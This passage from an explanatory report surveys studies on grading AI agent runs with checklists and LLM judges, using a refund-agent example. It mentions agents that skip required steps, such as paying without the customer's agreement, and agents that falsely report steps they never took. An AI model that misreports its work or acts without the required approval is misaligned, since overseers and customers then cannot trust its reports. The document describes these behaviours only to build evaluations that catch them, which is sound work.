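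If the record contains no sign of a step, either the agent skipped it or the record is incomplete. Qin and colleagues leave an item out of the pass ratio when their judge abstains for lack of evidence. This avoids blaming an agent for a gap in the log, but it can excuse a skipped step. Their stricter score, which requires that no item be unmet, doesn't count an abstention as a violation either.

The evidence part of an item can specify which verdict the judge should give when evidence is missing. If all contact with the customer goes through the chat, and the trajectory includes the whole chat, then the absence of an agreement means the agent didn't get one, and the item is unmet. If the customer could have agreed by phone, the judge should abstain and a person should review the run.

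Counting every abstention as "no" widened the gap between the average scores of passing and failing runs from 0.338 to 0.445 on a 0-to-1 scale. Qin and colleagues rejected this option because missing evidence doesn't prove failure. The wider gap is also partly artificial. Their method had already changed every item covered by the official tests to "yes" in runs that passed them, so most of the remaining abstentions were probably in failed runs.

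Their main experiment compared how well the checklists and a single overall score from the same judge separated runs that passed the official tests from runs that failed. Both methods used only the execution log. They were compared by AUC, the probability that a passing run scores higher than a failing one, where 0.5 is chance. The checklists reached 0.689 and the overall score 0.619. The paper reports a paired difference of 0.056, smaller than the 0.070 gap between those two figures, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.118. The interval includes zero, so the checklists' advantage is likely but not certain.

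Annotators also compared runs of the same task, 96 runs in all. Their preferences agreed with the checklist scores 73.0% of the time and with the overall score 61.3% of the time. Neither comparison measures how often the checklists catch a skipped step. Existing tests covered 82.3% of the items, and a benchmark's tests usually check the finished work, so the checklists may have had few items for steps that leave no trace in it.

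The method did much worse on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark. Qin and colleagues compared a successful and an unsuccessful attempt at each task, and 58 of the 74 pairs they could score were tied. The judge abstained on 42.1% of the items. The checklists were short, with 336 items for 100 tasks, but that was only part of the problem. In one pair, both attempts met all three items drawn from the task description, and only the official tests showed that one of them was wrong. Splitting those items further probably wouldn't have separated the attempts, because the log didn't show the difference.

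## Choosing and testing the level of detail

Studies that graded the same work at several levels of detail found different levels to be best. More detail helped in two of them but mostly did not help in the broadest comparison.

### Direct comparisons

The clearest result in favour of detail uses HealthBench, the set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, had several judges from the Qwen family score a good and a bad answer to the same conversation at four levels of detail:

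- no items, only an overall score;
- five general items, such as accuracy and completeness;
- 37 more specific items, each shared by many conversations;
- the items that physicians had written for that one conversation.

The judges picked the good answer most often when they used the most specific items. The 37 shared items also worked better than an overall score. The judges often marked both answers as meeting the coarser items, so many comparisons ended in a tie.

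However, the design favours specific items. Physicians wrote the good answers, and a language model wrote the bad ones to satisfy items from other, randomly chosen conversations. A bad answer can therefore be clear and accurate but miss what this patient needed, and a general item on communication won't detect that. The levels also differ in content, not just size, because an item about one patient's symptoms isn't just a smaller part of an item about accuracy.

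*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li et al., 2026) found a smaller gain on agent trajectories. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared successful and failed attempts at command-line tasks, scoring each attempt on three criteria: whether the agent met all the task's requirements, whether the output had the expected format, and whether the logs were free of signs of failure. Scores on a single criterion ranked the successful attempt higher in 75.2% to 76.4% of pairs, depending on the criterion, and the average of all three did so in 78.3%.

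Some of that gain may come from averaging more scores, since repeating the same evaluation 16 times raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5% with the criteria unchanged. The first criterion also covers every requirement of the task, so it is about as coarse as a criterion can be. The result supports evaluating several aspects of a run more than splitting requirements finely.

Kwok and colleagues give an example of skipped work in which two agents each had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. One waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. The other never made that comparison on the database it had been given. The judge noticed this but described it as a minor difference. On a scale of 1 to 5, it gave both runs the same score in 88 of 100 repetitions. A yes/no item on whether the agent made the comparison would leave less room to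 treat the omission as minor, but Kwok and colleagues did not try one.

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research institute RAND. They tested five grading methods with five judges on four sets of work that experts had already scored. The simplest method gave the judge the whole rubric in one call and asked for one score. Two others split the rubric, and the remaining two rewrote the prompt.

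In the first splitting method, criteria decomposition, a model broke the rubric into weighted sub-criteria. Dev and colleagues used it on student essays and on attempts to make language models give harmful answers. All five judges made larger errors with this method than with the single score on both sets. On the harmful-answer set, GPT-4.1's average error was 23.5% of the scale, compared with 9.8% for the single score.

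The second, called "list of items", sent each element of a good answer to the judge in a separate call and added up the yes/no verdicts. The table shows its average error, as a share of the scale, on written biology answers and on runs where agents used a DNA supplier's ordering system.

| Judge | Biology, one score | Biology, list of items | Agent runs, one score | Agent runs, list of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
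| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% | 6.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% | 10.5% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% | 4.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% | 3.8% | 8.6% |

On the biology answers, the list helped the three smaller judges and slightly hurt the two larger ones. On the agent runs, it hurt all five. There were only 48 biology answers and 70 agent runs, so the individual differences are uncertain.

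### Why the results differ

The studies defined a correct grade differently. Dhole and Agichtein, like Kwok and colleagues, tested whether the judge picked the better of two outputs, while Dev and colleagues tested whether it matched an expert's number. Dev and colleagues' experts had given each essay a single overall mark from 1 to 6, so a judge that also gives one overall mark has an advantage over one that adds up parts. For the biology answers, the experts had worked from a list of 1 to 22 elements per question, and the list helped at least the weaker judges.

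The judges also differed, and Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria in one prompt while larger ones can handle them together. They did not test reasoning models, and all five of their judges are now old, so current judges may have less need for separate prompts.

The studies also got their items from different sources. Physicians wrote the finest items in Dhole and Agichtein's comparison. In the RAND study, a model wrote the sub-criteria, and a program tuned their weights on artificial answers that other models had written and scored. Dev and colleagues think the weights fitted those answers too closely. Poor weights could therefore explain some of the errors that seem to come from splitting.

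None of the three studies counted how often the judge noticed a skipped requirement. Dev and colleagues recommend a single score as the default, which makes sense for predicting an expert's mark. But an evaluator looking for skipped work also needs to know which requirement the agent skipped, and a single score doesn't show that.

### Splitting items recursively

An evaluator can also let a procedure decide how far to split. Shen and colleagues developed one for comparing answers to open-ended questions:

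1. A model reads the task and eight sample answers and proposes a first set of items.
2. A judge checks every sample answer against every item.
3. If more than two of the eight answers meet an item, the model writes two narrower items.
4. A filter rejects a new item that contradicts an existing one, or whose meaning an existing one already covers by 70% or more.
5. Another filter rejects items that favour the output of a weak model, Llama3-8B, over that of a stronger one, GPT-4o.
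6. The process repeats until the filters have rejected more than 15 proposals.

The last stage sets the weights. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the items' verdicts, which records how much each verdict varies and which verdicts vary together, then the weights are

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. This gives less weight to items that tend to pass and fail together. Take $k$ items whose verdicts vary equally, have a correlation of $r$ with one another and are unrelated to the rest. Compared with an unrelated item of the same variance, each has a weight of

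$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)r}}$$

If five items about the refund email nearly always get the same verdict, together they would count about $\sqrt{5}$, or 2.2, times as much as one independent item, instead of five times. The formula therefore reduces the hidden weight of an over-split requirement but doesn't remove it.

The formula can also give too much weight to items that almost every output meets, because their verdicts vary little. An independent item that 99% of runs meet would count about five times as much as one that half of them meet, whether it concerns the identity check or the email's subject line. An evaluator who copies the method also needs more than eight runs, because eight are too few to estimate the correlations among 20 items reliably.

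Shen and colleagues tested the items on two sets of answer pairs. JudgeBench contains pairs of answers to difficult questions, and they used the 350 pairs in which GPT-4o wrote both answers. PPE has about 10,200 pairs, and people had chosen one answer from each. The table shows how often the judge preferred the right answer.

| Items | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1, PPE |
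|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the task alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| Split and filtered, correlation weights | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Splitting and filtering together added 2 to 7 points to items written with sample answers, though the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The weights added another 3 or 4 points. The choice of sample answers had a larger effect than any of these steps. Half of the samples came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and when a small Llama model supplied them instead, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 73.3% to 60.3%.

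#### When the procedure splits too far

The average JudgeBench question began with 7.4 items and ended with about 20. Shen and colleagues recognise that the procedure can go too far, and one of their examples shows how. A user asks for the shortest possible sales email for a website speed service. The first seven items are reasonable and include a 100-word limit. The final list has 30 items and no word limit. It calls for an analogy, case studies, statistics, a free audit, details of the technology and, in two separate items, better search rankings. No short email could meet all of these requirements, and the user asked for very few of them.

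The splitting rule makes this likely because it treats an item as too coarse when several good answers meet it, even though good answers should meet a clear requirement. If all eight sample refund runs verified the customer's identity, the rule would split that item, and could end up requiring details that only some agents happened to include. For finding skipped work, it is better to split an item when an incomplete run passes it.

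The filter based on the stronger model can also remove a necessary item. If GPT-4o paid refunds without asking the customer more often than Llama3-8B did, the filter would reject the item that requires the customer's agreement. Shen and colleagues recommend turning off or replacing the filter where people may prefer qualities such as caution or brevity.

### Finding requirements in the differences between attempts

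Splitting can only refine what the first items cover. To find missing requirements, *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares several attempts at the same task. It records the verdicts in a grid, with a row for each item and a column for each attempt, and looks for differences between attempts that no row captures.

In their example, a user wants a column of totals added to a spreadsheet. One agent writes formulas, while another pastes in the same numbers as fixed values. Both attempts pass every item, but only the formulas will update when the user changes the data, which suggests adding an item for this difference.

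The grid can also reveal an unfair item, because attempts that did the task properly will fail it. An item that gets the same verdict on every attempt may be trivial, but Hasanbeig and colleagues warn against deleting it for that reason alone, since all the attempts may have met a real requirement.

A test on 259 spreadsheet tasks compared the method's rubrics with baseline rubrics that the same model wrote from the task and the starting workbook. An output counted as wrong if fewer than 80% of the cells that needed changing were correct. The judge passed 29.5% of the wrong outputs when using the new rubrics and 42.6% when using the baseline ones. Of the 190 outputs that the benchmark's checker accepted, the judge failed none with the new rubrics and 2.6% with the baseline ones. The baseline rubrics were nearly five times as long and covered more of the required fixes, so length and coverage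 alone were not enough to stop wrong work from passing.

This improvement came from giving the model that wrote the rubrics better instructions and showing it how the correct workbook differed from the original. Comparing attempts doesn't explain it, because in the main experiment the method used one attempt at a time, and its first draft of each rubric did about as well as the revised version.

Attempts from three models did lead to useful rubric revisions. On the 27 tasks with revisions, the share of required fixes that the rubrics covered rose from 38.5% to 48.6%. AI reviewers examined 19 of the revisions and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful. One kind of harmful revision accepted a mistake that all three models had made.

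Skipped steps have the same problem. If every refund agent pays without asking for agreement, the attempts don't differ there, so the evaluator won't find that item by comparing them and has to get it from the shop's instructions.

### A quality score that rewards merging

It would be convenient to choose between checklists by computing a quality score from their wording. Aich and colleagues show how this can favour the wrong one. They had five simulated experts propose objectives for a task and rate how relevant each item was to each objective. With $M$ items, objective weights $W_j$ that add up to one, and relevance ratings $R_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, a checklist's weighted relevance is

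$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_j W_j R_{ij}$$

Suppose the refund has six equally important objectives, and each of the six items is fully relevant to one objective and irrelevant to the others. The score is 1/6, or 0.17. If the evaluator merges the items in pairs, each new item is relevant to two objectives, and the score doubles to 0.33. A single item, "the agent handled the refund as instructed", would be relevant to all six objectives and score 1, the maximum.

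The formula explains why merging items made the 60 expert-written rubrics look more relevant. Their weighted relevance rose by 1.50 standard deviations ($d = +1.50$), and it rose further as more items were merged. A model rewarded for writing relevant items would therefore learn to write compound ones. Aich and colleagues recommend reporting the number of items alongside any such score, which would expose the merging. But the number alone doesn't measure quality either, because adding trivial items increases it.

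Having a model inspect the checklist is also unreliable. Aich and colleagues damaged 480 rubrics in known ways, left another 60 unchanged, and showed all 540 to Claude Opus 4.8. The model named the fault, or correctly said there was none, in 56.7% of cases, but recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

### Fine verdicts with grouped scoring

A checklist can be more detailed for judging than for scoring. The judge gives a verdict on each atomic item, and a program then combines the verdicts into groups or checks that the run met every mandatory item.

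Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, scores professional tasks in this way. The benchmark tests whether a model recognises what kind of problem it has been given, and each of its 223 tasks has 15 yes/no items. Five are mandatory, five reward depth and five reward excellence. The judge sees the output and one item at a time, so it can't let success on one item make up for failure on another. If $g$ and $h$ are the shares met in the two optional sets, then

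$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any mandatory item is unmet} \\ 0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An output that misses one mandatory item and meets the other 14 has a pass ratio of 93%, but Maloo scores it zero. In one task, the model drafts an improvement plan for an employee who is likely to sue. If even one goal depends on colleagues' cooperation, he could use it to argue against the whole plan, so Maloo gives no credit for the rest. The outputs that scored zero still met about half of the optional items, which an ordinary pass ratio would have credited.

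Under this rule, one false fail on a mandatory item gives a correct output a score of zero. If the judge wrongly fails each of the five mandatory items in 3% of correct outputs, and the errors are independent, 14% of correct outputs score zero.

KWBench also deliberately combines the easy checks in each task, such as whether the output includes figures and names from the source documents, into one mandatory compound item. A model that fails this item probably hasn't read the documents, so it matters little which figure is missing. The refund checklist could combine its 18 trivial items in the same way, and the run without the agreement would then score 6/7, or 86%, instead of 96%. This only suits details that nobody would mind losing, since the compound item may pass even when one of them is missing.

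For the refund's real requirements, a program could form three groups: eligibility (a and b), payment (c and d) and records (e and f). It would count a group as met only if both its items were met. The run without the agreement would meet two of the three groups, and the separate verdicts would still show what the agent skipped. If (c) were mandatory, the run would fail outright. The evaluator could change the groups or the mandatory items later without rerunning the judge.

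The evaluator shouldn't save calls by asking the judge for one verdict per group. "The agent handled the payment correctly" is a compound item, and the judge could pass it because the money went to the right card. With the judge from the earlier example, which often overlooked one part of a compound item, the payment group would wrongly pass 46% of the time with one verdict, but 10% if a program combined two separate verdicts. In the medical training study, one overall score worked as well as grouped items, but that study measured the quality of the trained model's answers, not how often the judge caught an omission.

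### Testing a checklist with planted omissions

The most direct way to test a checklist is to take good work, remove the part that meets one requirement, and check whether the judge detects the omission. Software engineers test their own tests this way in mutation analysis, where they put deliberate faults into a program and count how many the tests detect. Hasanbeig and colleagues compare how often a rubric passes wrong work and how often it fails correct work to the score from mutation analysis.

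For the refund, the evaluator starts with runs that a person has confirmed meet all six requirements. These runs should include different valid routes, such as checking the date before the identity. The evaluator then copies the runs and removes the work for one requirement from each copy, leaving everything else unchanged.

Each copy has to be internally consistent. If the evaluator deletes the customer's agreement but the confirmation email still says "as you agreed", the judge may pass the run because of the email or fail it because of the contradiction. Deleting the step from the agent's instructions and rerunning the agent produces a more natural omission, while the judge keeps the full checklist. Since real agents sometimes report steps they didn't take, some copies should also have the agent falsely state that the customer agreed.

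A few copies should remove only part of a requirement. For example, moving the customer's agreement to after the payment tests whether the item on agreement covers the order of events.

The table gives invented results for the three refund checklists, with 20 altered copies for each requirement and 50 intact runs. A catch means the judge marked the item covering the missing requirement as unmet.

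| Requirement removed | 2 items | 6 items | 24 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Identity check | 15 | 19 | 19 |
| (b) Return window | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| (c) Agreement before payment | 7 | 18 | 18 |
| (d) Original payment method | 14 | 19 | 19 |
| (e) Reason logged | 11 | 19 | 19 |
| (f) Confirmation email | 13 | 20 | 20 |
| **Caught, of 120** | **72** | **113** | **113** |
| **Intact runs failed, of 50** | **1** | **3** | **11** |

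The last row assumes that a run must satisfy every item to pass. The evaluator should also try the scoring rule that will be used in practice, because a run can sometimes pass even when the judge catches an omission. With a pass mark of 90%, most of the runs whose omissions the judge caught would still pass the 24-item checklist.

The two-item checklist misses 13 of the 20 runs that lack the customer's agreement. The item that should have caught them covers four requirements, so the evaluator gives the agreement its own item and judges the same runs again. The evaluator keeps the split if the new checklist catches more of them, then repeats the process for the other requirements until each has its own item, which gives the six-item checklist.

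That checklist still fails to flag two runs that lack the agreement, but further splitting is unlikely to help because the item is already atomic. The evaluator should read the judge's reasons for those two verdicts. The item may need clearer wording, the judge's input may not have included the conversation, or the judge may be too weak.

The 18 extra items on the longest checklist catch nothing new and fail eight more intact runs. Per-item attribution can show which items caused those failures. Before dropping an item, the evaluator should check that at least one altered copy omits what it covers, because otherwise the item had no chance to catch anything. If nobody would mind the omission, the evaluator can remove the item or merge it with other such items. Otherwise, the evaluator should keep it and add altered copies that omit what it covers.

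Twenty copies are enough to reveal large differences, such as 7 catches versus 18, but not small ones, such as 18 versus 19. A checklist that catches 18 of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The evaluator has also now fitted the checklist to these runs, so the final count of catches and false fails should come from new runs.
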